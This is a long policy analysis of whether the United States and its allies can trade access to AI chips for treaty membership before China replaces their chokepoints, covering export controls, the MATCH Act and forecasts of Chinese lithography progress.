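# Using semiconductor chokepoints to win AI treaty membership before they erode

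## The argument and what it assumes

A semiconductor chokepoint is a step in chipmaking that only a few suppliers can perform, which lets them deny it to others. The United States and its allies control several chokepoints in the production of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. China is working to develop its own replacement for each one. One proposal for governing AI would use this control while it lasts by supplying the chips only to countries that join an international agreement on AI.

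Suppose governments agree that nobody may train the most powerful AI models without passing certain safety tests. A country with cheap electricity, spare land and money to invest declines to join. Companies that want to avoid the tests can build data centres there and train what they like, so the members accept the restrictions but gain little safety. But the country cannot make the chips those data centres need, and buys them from companies in the member countries. Should the members offer it chips in exchange for joining, and should they hurry to do so before it can buy from China instead?

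A country in that position is a haven state, meaning that it lies outside an AI agreement and firms could do there what the agreement forbids its members. O'Keefe (2024) designs a treaty around this problem in *Chips for Peace* and observes that states may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent. The temptation probably grows as more countries sign up, because those still without rules face less competition for that capital and talent.

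A key state is a country whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose, because it makes chips, hosts large data centres or develops leading models. A haven state that attracts enough data centres becomes a key state. China is a key state on all three counts, and it is also trying to end the dependence that the bargain relies on. Most potential havens have no chip industry and want finished accelerators. China wants those too, along with the machines and materials to make its own.

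### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an accelerator by using specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia relies on a foundry, a factory that produces chips to other firms' designs, to make its processors. For the most advanced chips, that usually means TSMC in Taiwan.

The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern of light onto it, develops the image, and etches away or deposits material where the pattern allows. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

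Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and it largely decides how small the features can be. A standard formula gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. k₁ summarises how well the foundry runs the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25.

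Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine work use light of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, NA reaches about 0.93 and the limit is roughly 52 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines put water in the gap, which raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Their NA is lower, 0.33 in the standard model, but the much shorter wavelength lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. China can still import some immersion DUV machines.

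The 36-nanometre limit applies to a single exposure. A foundry can get round it with multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, with the lines of the second falling between the lines of the first. This lets a factory with only DUV machines make features that would otherwise require EUV. But every extra exposure takes machine time and adds processing steps, and a slight misalignment between exposures can ruin the chip, so the factory gets fewer working chips from each wafer and each one costs more. The ban on EUV sales therefore makes advanced chips slower and more expensive for China to produce, but not impossible.

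To train a large model, the processor must exchange data with memory very fast, so manufacturers stack memory chips on top of one another and place the stacks right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Marciniak stresses that this step affects the speed, the power use and the share of units that work, so it is no longer a cheap finishing step. Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged accelerators in servers, which go to a data centre.

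A country that wants independence has to replace the whole chain, because a factory with excellent lithography but no suitable memory cannot produce accelerators. The members also depend on one another, which Marciniak calls "asymmetric interdependence". American firms lead in design and software but rely on Asian factories, and those factories rely on imported equipment. No single government can therefore control the chain, and the group can do so only while its members act together.

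### Five premises

The members' leverage over a country is what it would lose if they refused it access to their chips. That loss is A − B, where A is what access is worth to the country and B is what its best alternative is worth, such as Chinese chips, smuggled chips, or computing power rented abroad. If C is what the country would lose by following the agreement's rules, then access to chips alone is enough reason for it to join only when A − B is greater than C.

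Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values access to the members' chips at 10 and its best alternative at 3, and that it puts the burden of following the treaty's rules at 4. The members' leverage is the difference between the first two values, 7. This exceeds the burden, so the country joins. If better Chinese chips raise the value of the alternative to 7, the leverage falls to 3 and the country turns down the same offer, even though the members' chips are as good as before.

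The case for trading access soon rests on five premises.

1. The leverage exists. The members can keep chips away from a country that refuses to join, and the country would be noticeably worse off. "Who controls the chokepoints and how access is cut off" tests this.
2. The leverage is shrinking. It is a wasting asset, something that loses value with time whether or not anyone uses it. "How fast China is replacing foreign chipmaking technology" tests this for China itself, and "When China could supply chips to other countries" tests it for everyone else.
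3. The leverage can buy membership. Governments can turn access to chips into an offer that a reluctant country accepts. "How chip access could be exchanged for treaty membership" covers the design of such an offer, and "What supply advantages have bought in earlier agreements" covers the record.
4. Membership outlasts the leverage. A country that joined for the chips stays, and keeps the rules, once it can get chips elsewhere. The same section on earlier agreements has the evidence.
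5. Using the leverage does not destroy it faster than it pays. "Whether pressure speeds up the loss of control" takes this up.

The premises can fail separately. If the second is false, the members may still have a good bargain to offer, but they have no reason to rush. If the fourth is false, they can rush and succeed, but little of the benefit will remain ten years later. "When to use the leverage" combines the rate of loss and the effect of pressure into a decision about timing.

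The second premise needs to specify a country. China can stop depending on foreign chips once it makes enough for itself. A haven state in the Gulf or South-East Asia gains an alternative only when China has an exportable surplus, meaning more AI chips than it needs at home. That could come years later, so the members might lose their leverage over China while they still have it over the havens.

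The fourth premise looks the weakest on its face. In O'Keefe's design, a state that breaks the rules risks expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced AI hardware and software. This is the same leverage that brought the state in, so when B rises, the reasons to join and to obey both weaken, and something else has to keep the member in the treaty. O'Keefe suggests a commitment to share the benefits of AI with members that would otherwise miss out, but warns that a state might take shared computing power or models and then defect. Chips raise the same problem, because a country's installed base keeps working after new sales stop. A government could join, fill its data centres and leave. Accelerators age quickly and each new generation is more efficient, so the advantage would not last long, but the government may only want it for a few years.

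Marciniak describes a general mechanism that bears on the fifth premise. Restrictions hurt at once because nobody can qualify new suppliers quickly, but over time they encourage stockpiling, domestic research and parallel industries. A refusal now therefore raises B later. A bargain may involve few refusals, however, because a country that accepts the offer gets its chips and has less reason to pay for substitutes. The damage depends on how often the members have to carry out the threat, and against whom.

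### Who argues that the window is closing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) contains the most explicit statement that time is running out, although the paper covers a narrower subject. It sorts 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware by what they do (monitor, verify or enforce) and by how close they are to working. Governments can already inspect data centres, meter their electricity and use records that cloud companies keep. The tools that a treaty between many states would need most are still at the research stage. They include circuits that count how many operations a chip has performed, records that prove how a developer trained a model, and off-switches that disable a chip unless an authority keeps renewing its licence.

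Someone has to make chip companies build such features in. While a few firms in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, those countries' governments can order it, but a country with its own factories can leave the features out. In Ansari's account, the window therefore stays open only as long as chipmaking remains concentrated.

Ansari then compares the time needed to deploy the on-chip mechanisms with the time left before the window closes. An earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues allows 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. Work that began when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari estimates that the window will close around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, the fastest programme would finish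 months before the window closes and the slowest about two years after.

These dates deserve only modest weight. They mark the edges of two scenarios and do not come from a model of Chinese chipmaking. The readiness ratings are one author's reading of the literature, as Ansari acknowledges. The paper also names three trends that narrow the window: the spread of chip manufacturing, methods for training a model across many distant sites, and improvements that let developers reach a given capability with less computing. The last two could make hardware controls easier to evade even if no new country made an advanced chip. Lower computing needs could also reduce A for a country content with older capabilities, though a country that wants the most powerful models may want every chip it can get.

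A window for building features into chips also does not translate directly into a window for trading chips for membership. In one respect the trade is quicker, because members could offer accelerators already on sale without waiting for new circuits. But they would want to know whether a new member was keeping the rules, and some of the best ways of checking do not exist yet. The conditions could also deter buyers. Ansari expects importing countries to resist chips that a foreign government can switch off, and in the terms used earlier that resistance adds to C. The paper expressly leaves aside which governments would accept such terms. It therefore supports the second premise but gives much less support to the third and fourth.

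### Which AI treaties exist

An offer of membership also requires a treaty to join. The nearest thing to a binding international AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) states that the convention's purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how powerful a model may become.

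The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. No further ratification had come to light by 4 December. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom have signed, but China, South Korea, India and the Gulf states are not on the list.

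The treaty has 21 signatures but only one ratification, which matters for any plan to trade chips for membership. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, explains that a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but only ratification makes it a full party. It adds that governments gain in reputation from signing while putting off detailed changes to their own laws. Members that supply chips in return for a signature could therefore gain very little. Ratification followed by compliance is worth trading chips for, but members will have to offer more to get it.

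Agreements to limit the development of advanced AI are still proposals. Ansari described the international schemes based on computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, which is the haven problem at the scale of a single firm. OpenAI's proposal binds no government. A coalition ready to trade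 chips for membership would first have to write the agreement, leaving less time to use the chokepoints before they erode.

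## Who controls the chokepoints and how access is cut off

A coalition can trade chips for treaty membership only if it can also withhold them. Four steps in the supply chain give the United States and its allies most of that power: design software, lithography, leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging. American companies dominate design software, a Dutch company dominates lithography, and a Taiwanese company dominates both fabrication and packaging. The United States therefore needs help from abroad to cut off anyone's access to accelerators or the machines that make them.

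### How concentrated each step is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They take each supplier's market share in per cent, square it and add up the results. In chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, both American, each have roughly 30% of the market. Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm with its headquarters in the United States, has about 15%. Those three shares give

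30² + 30² + 15² = 900 + 900 + 225 = 2,025

Many small firms share the remaining quarter and add little to the score, because the square of a small share is tiny. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) applied the index to the whole chain of inputs behind AI. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 because only ASML makes the machines. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because one company does close to 90% of the work. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, scores 4,174 and comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Businesses closer to the user are much less concentrated, with cloud computing scoring 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150.

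In the table, the scores for lithography and packaging are Akimitsu's. Those for design software and fabrication are rough calculations from rounded market shares.

| Step | Main suppliers and home states | Index | What a refused buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the United States) | about 2,000 | Updates, support and the tools for designing on the newest processes |
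| Leading-edge lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 10,000 | EUV machines, and with them the cheap route to the finest features |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) far behind | about 5,000 for all contract chipmaking, higher for the most advanced chips | A factory that can make its best designs in volume |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 8,100 | The means of joining processor and memory into one accelerator |

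The index counts companies, but governments decide whether to cut off access. Design software has the lowest score in the table, yet the US government can cut it off almost alone because all three leading suppliers are headquartered in the United States. It did so in May 2025 by requiring them to obtain licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later during trade talks. Lithography has the highest possible score, but ASML needs export licences from the Dutch government.

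A high score also does not prove that buyers have no alternative. Akimitsu argues that each step is narrow enough for the index to show a real bottleneck, since users cannot substitute around it. This is slightly overstated for EUV, because chipmakers can use multipatterning on immersion DUV machines instead, at greater cost. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an analysis from early December 2026, estimate that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. That alone doubles the cost of each working chip, before the foundry pays for the extra exposures. With EUV already barred, the debate in Washington is now about immersion DUV machines, which ASML and Japan's Nikon both make.

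Akimitsu also explains why the threat has to be withholding an input rather than raising its price. Each input is a small share of the final product's cost. If a component makes up 5% of an accelerator's cost, doubling its price raises the total by only 5%, whereas withholding it stops production. The same reasoning applies to the materials that China controls. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores close to 9,800, and China produces almost all of it. A coalition that cuts off Chinese factories has to expect that China can withhold materials in return.

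### Tools and finished chips are separate levers

Refusing to sell tools and design software limits the chips China can make, while refusing to sell finished chips limits what other states can run. A Gulf state with large data centres and no chip factories would lose nothing if ASML stopped selling to it, but a ban on accelerators would leave it with ageing hardware within a few years. Both refusals would hurt China, but the loss of tools would probably hurt it for longer because it hopes to replace foreign accelerators with its own.

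The two levers also reinforce each other. Slowing China's chipmaking keeps Chinese accelerators a poor alternative, which preserves the coalition's leverage even over countries that don't buy lithography machines.

The United States applies its export controls unevenly. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement for advanced accelerators, which already covered China, to much of the Middle East, which allowed it to legally refuse chips to potential havens. Its policy on China has shifted back and forth. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December 2026) that the Trump administration lets Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to Chinese customers case by case, although Nvidia has stopped doing so. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips, which are one generation newer, to China and other countries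 of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking tools. A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

### How much control survives the sale

A seller keeps much more control over some forms of access than others. In an October 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, compared computing that a customer uses remotely, chips that a country imports, and chips that it makes itself. Machines that need servicing fall between imported chips and fully domestic production in how much control the seller keeps.

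**Rented computing** leaves the supplier with the most control, because the customer's work runs in somebody else's data centre and the owner can end the service at any time. It is also a large part of what China uses. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms can access computing power equal to nearly a million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. That is about as much as all the Chinese-designed chips in China provide. He put the American total above 30 million and warned that all such estimates are imprecise.

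Cutting off a tenant still requires the data centre's owner to know the tenant's true identity and to answer to a government that wants the service to end. Many more companies rent out computing than make EUV machines, as the low score for cloud computing suggests. Eastland reported that the Commerce Department took a first step in November 2026 with a rule against Chinese access to clusters of chips that could train advanced models. The AI Overwatch Act has provisions with the same purpose.

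**Exported chips.** Brown points out that the seller's leverage lies at the moment of export. After that, the seller can refuse only further chips and newer generations. Location tracking would add some leverage. It does not switch chips off, but it can reveal that they have gone to a forbidden customer, so the seller knows whom to refuse next time. In the week of Eastland's report, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States to adopt software that can show where processors are.

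**Machines that need servicing.** The seller of a lithography machine keeps more control over it than the seller of a chip does, because the machine relies for years on the maker's parts, software and engineers. But the seller has no say over where the many chips it helps to produce go. An immersion machine costs $60–80 million according to Brown, and the owner will do a lot to keep it running. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that Chinese factories would see yields deteriorate within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times expects the machines would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart, so the threat to withdraw service may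 work only once.

Brown thinks outsiders would have very little leverage over China if it could make as many chips as it wanted with its own supply chain. China can't do that yet. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are made in Chinese factories, but those factories use imported lithography machines, so whoever controls the parts and maintenance for those machines still has some influence over Chinese production.

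### The legal steps

The US Commerce Department runs most export controls on chips and tools. Its basic control is a licence requirement, which bars companies from sending a listed item to a listed destination without the department's approval. How restrictive this is depends largely on how officials review applications. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, and under a policy of denial, an application has almost no chance.

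An entity listing attaches a licence requirement to a named company, so even fairly ordinary goods may need a licence if that company is the customer. The obvious way around this is to buy through a subsidiary. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended the controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, but Trump then agreed to suspend the rule for a year. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary by amuse on X opposing the act, recounts the suspension as an example of what the US can gain from a negotiable rule.

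The US government needs a legal basis to block the export of a machine made in the Netherlands. One basis is American content, since US rules cover a foreign product once its American parts exceed a set share of its value. During Trump's first term, an EUV machine bound for a Chinese customer fell below that share, so the US government could not forbid the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

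The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. The Trump administration used it against Huawei in 2020. TSMC's factories rely on American tools and software, so TSMC could no longer make chips for Huawei without an American licence, and it stopped. The Commerce Department has since applied the rule to chipmaking equipment as well.

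Limits on servicing go further because they apply to machines the customer already owns. The MATCH Act defines servicing to include repairs, installation, calibration, software updates, training and advice on improving a process, whether provided on site or remotely.

A foreign company could in principle ignore these controls. ASML does not, because it makes light sources in San Diego, buys other American components and sells to American chipmakers, all of which Washington can threaten. The threat is weaker against a company that needs little from the United States, and some companies may decide to reduce their dependence for that reason.

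### Why Washington needs its allies

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended its controls to the best DUV machines. The United States went further and required American licences for two somewhat older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch updated their rules and took back licensing of both models, according to ASML disclosures cited by amuse on X. This was a partial success for persuasion, because the Dutch can still grant licences. Brown says that China is still allowed to buy the 1980i, which is good enough to make the processors in Huawei's accelerators.

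Cutting off access would require Japan's consent as well as the Netherlands'. Japan's Nikon is the only other established supplier of immersion machines, so if only the Dutch refused to sell, some Chinese orders would go to Nikon. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, sells equipment for other steps in chipmaking. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.

Taiwan's consent matters most for finished chips, since TSMC makes and packages the processors. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, on its own list of companies that need export permits. South Korea worries about a ban covering all of China because it would cripple the large factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run there, which depend on foreign tools. Both versions of the MATCH Act therefore exempt existing factories in China whose owners are based outside the countries of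 concern, which also protects TSMC's Chinese factory.

Each of these governments can weaken the coalition by staying out, so each can ask for something in return for joining. A treaty that guarantees chips to its members also has to guarantee that its suppliers will not lose business to one another.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would put this mixture of persuasion and coercion on a timetable. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the act's main targets. The act's stated aim is to stop China from buying from foreign suppliers what American companies are not allowed to sell it.

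American officials first draw up a list of equipment that China cannot make for itself and a list of factories that make or could help to make advanced chips. They ask the allies that produce this equipment to adopt equivalent controls, then report to Congress on whether each ally has done so. If an ally has not, the Commerce Department imposes American controls on that ally's exports.

The legal claim behind the last step covers every item with any American content, and every item containing a chip designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so the American position in design software helps give Washington a claim over Dutch lithography machines.

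Two texts show how much room there is for disagreement. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) was introduced on 13 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee the same month, and the committee approved its bill by 36 votes to 8.

| | U.S. Senate text | U.S. House of Representatives text |
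|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| What triggers controls on an ally's exports | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine US security | Controls follow unless officials certify that all allies have complied |
| Equipment named | All immersion DUV machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools | Equipment already under strict licensing, and specified entries in the US control list |
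| When a rival's tools count as a replacement | Comparable quality, and enough to meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern | Comparable quality and "high volume", with no percentage |
| Treatment of licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The House bill also began with a 150-day deadline, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April. The committee text has a longer deadline but is harsher than the Senate text in one respect, because its controls take effect by default. The Senate text requires officials to find that further delay would do real harm before they act against an ally, and an administration that wants to keep negotiating could decline to make that finding. The House text also forbids officials to use the extension to settle for allied rules weaker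 than the American ones.

Under the Senate text, a chokepoint counts as replaced when China and the other countries of concern can supply three-quarters of their own demand with tools that a chipmaker outside those countries would be content to use. That is a demanding standard, and the Senate text applies it only once, on the day the bill becomes law. The House text requires a new review each year for five years, so equipment outside its fixed minimum list could stop qualifying as a chokepoint as China catches up.

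#### Its place in the defence bill

The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 27 August Semafor reported that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to include it and that the White House was opposed. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called for its inclusion (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

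It now looks likely to succeed. Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the MATCH Act along with the two bills on finished chips. Her sources described the changes as minimal, with one concession to the toolmakers. Earlier drafts would have barred them from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would let them do so with US permission. The value of that concession depends on how often the US government grants permission.

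The deadline in the final version was still uncertain that day because Congress had not published the text. The Hindustan Times analysis reports that allies have eight months, which matches the House's 240 days. Many other reports still use the 150 days from the original bills.

#### European objections and ASML's revenue

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. On 23 June trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma took his objections to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). By 18 November the Dutch had formally rejected the bill, calling its reach into other countries "unacceptable" and insisting that export licensing is a national decision. On 25 November foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to make sure it did not pass. Two days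 later Stan (2026) reported a further complaint that the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry (*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The European Union has since objected too.

There is less German opposition on record. IO+ names Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, among those who warn that selective enforcement could damage European trust in the United States. This is not a formal position of the German government, though Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf make the optics and lasers for ASML's EUV machines. Critics complained that Washington wanted to stop ASML's sales while Nvidia kept selling chips to China. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that Congress is likely to restrict both together.

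ASML has a lot of revenue at stake, but less than it did. Zhang puts China at 29.1% of the company's net sales in 2025 and about 20% of expected sales in 2026. IO+ gives 33% for 2025, a difference that may come from counting machines without servicing. In October IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk, most of a year's business in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. He also argued that the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The softer rule on servicing should reduce the loss, and Dutch consent should become easier to win as China's share of sales falls. Other toolmakers may be harder to win over, because Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron earn a larger share of their revenue in China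 than ASML does.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the MATCH Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. This is a reason to drop the bill, according to amuse on X. Current law tells the president to seek allied controls "to the extent possible", which lets him accept a partial offer, while the bill would fix in advance what an ally has to give. The argument for keeping the bill is at least as strong, because allies have less reason to wait out a threat that the president cannot trade away. The House text in particular would make waiting pointless.

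The rigidity is a more serious problem for a bargain with China. Both texts let Washington lift its controls on an ally's exports once that ally has adopted equivalent ones, but neither provides for lifting them because China has joined an AI agreement. A president who wanted to offer Beijing immersion machines in return for ratification would have to find a way to allow the sale under a policy of denial, or ask Congress to change the law.

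## How fast China is replacing foreign chipmaking technology

Chinese companies already supply much of the equipment that etches and coats wafers in Chinese factories. They have only just started to deliver immersion lithography machines, and no one has reported a Chinese EUV machine exposing a wafer. But Chinese chipmakers have learned to make AI accelerators with immersion machines bought from ASML. The coalition's leverage over China is therefore shrinking faster for some technologies than for others. The technologies China is slowest to replace matter most, because it has to replace the whole chain to escape that leverage.

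### Other tools and design software

Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's target of 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026) cites these figures from China's semiconductor industry association. The domestic share was above 40% for etching and thin-film deposition, 25% for measuring equipment and 18% for lithography.

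The 18% figure makes China's position look stronger than it is. Nikkei figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *China only produces 1% of critical litho chipmaking tools* put the domestic share of lithography at 1% in 2024. The two counts probably cover different machines, since most of the 18% is tools for packaging and for older kinds of chips. Neither is evidence that China has a useful supply of its own immersion machines.

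Domestic toolmakers' market share will probably keep rising, because Chinese factories that add capacity now have to buy at least half of their equipment from them. The rule also makes market share a worse guide to quality, since a factory may fill its quota with domestic tools for the easier steps and keep imported ones for the hardest. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025, but in March 2026 its head and other industry leaders called the domestic tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

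Progress in design software is harder to measure, partly because a company can keep using the programs it has after the supplier cuts it off, and needs updates mainly when its foundry moves to a new process. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* concludes that China still lags in chip design but has advanced in high-bandwidth memory. China's main state chip fund is redirecting $47.5 billion towards lithography and design software, which suggests that Beijing sees both as weak points.

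### A forecast from ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast for lithography is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which AI Futures Project and The Substrate published in June 2026. It covers two generations of chips, 7 nm and 5 nm. The labels no longer measure part of the circuit, but smaller numbers still mean denser circuits. TSMC began selling 7 nm chips in 2018, and Huawei's current accelerators belong to that generation.

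The forecast estimates when Chinese factories will begin large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with domestic immersion machines, and of chips at 5 nm or better with domestic EUV machines, using two methods for each date. A few working chips from a laboratory would not count.

The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to go from its first work on a technology to commercial production, then adds that time to the year China began. The product-level method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine, then adds the time ASML and its customers needed from that point. Each method has an early and a late version, depending on which dates one picks.

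| Forecast | Gap in the original history | Chinese starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry, early | First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | Founding of SMEE, China's oldest lithography company (2002) | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry, late | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first comparable machine (2011) | 2038 |
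| Immersion DUV, product, early | ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | Prototype by Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei (2025) | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, product, late | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 11 years | The same prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | First industry consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
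| EUV, industry, late | The same 23 years | Start of serious commercial work (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | ASML's demonstration machine as of 2008 to 2020: 12 years | State-backed prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | ASML's demonstration machine as of 2006 to 2020: 14 years | The same prototype (2025) | 2039 |

For immersion DUV the midpoints are 2035 by the first method and 2034–35 by the second. For EUV they are 2041 and 2038.

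The close agreement on DUV is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods rely on ASML's history and mostly on the same finishing date. The ranges show how the estimates change with the chosen dates, not how likely China is to finish within them. AI Futures Project notes that one could count China's progress from 2008, when the government launched a second lithography programme. Adding 30 years then gives 2038 instead of 2032.

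Another problem with the 30-year gap is that it measures how fast the whole industry moved as well as how hard the machine is to build. There was no demand for 7 nm chips in 1988, and ASML spent much of the next three decades building machines for the generations in between. China, by contrast, already has customers for 7 nm chips. This is a reason to trust the product-level dates somewhat more, although they depend on an outsider's guess about how good a secret prototype is.

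### Reasons to expect earlier or later dates

China can skip some of ASML's mistakes. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. Sources in China's state EUV project told Reuters that its prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. About 100 recent graduates on the project take components apart to learn how they work, and engineers can also study China's imported DUV machines. Hackers have also targeted ASML repeatedly.

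Chinese suppliers have less reason than ASML's did to worry about whether EUV will make money, because they know the state wants the machine and will help pay for it. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, compared with a few dozen in the early years of EUV. AI may also speed up development, since an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some experiments. How much time AI would save is one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

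China might also find a different route. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns against assuming that China must follow the Western path from DUV to EUV. A group at Tsinghua University wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator. If this worked, ASML's history would be a poor guide to how long China will take, but the project is still far from producing a machine that prints chips.

Most causes of delay arise after a machine first works. A toolmaker improves its product by watching it run in a busy factory, and the TSMC division director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have had little reason to help Chinese toolmakers this way while they could buy from ASML. SMEE, a Chinese toolmaker, completed a prototype 90 nm lithography machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics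 had checked the country's lithography machines but no factory had dared to switch one on.

Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers were already world leaders when they began work on EUV, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals that even DUV machines need, so a domestic machine could still depend on Japan for them. Export controls on measuring, etching and deposition tools also make it harder to develop one, because a factory can't properly test an advanced lithography machine without advanced equipment for the other steps.

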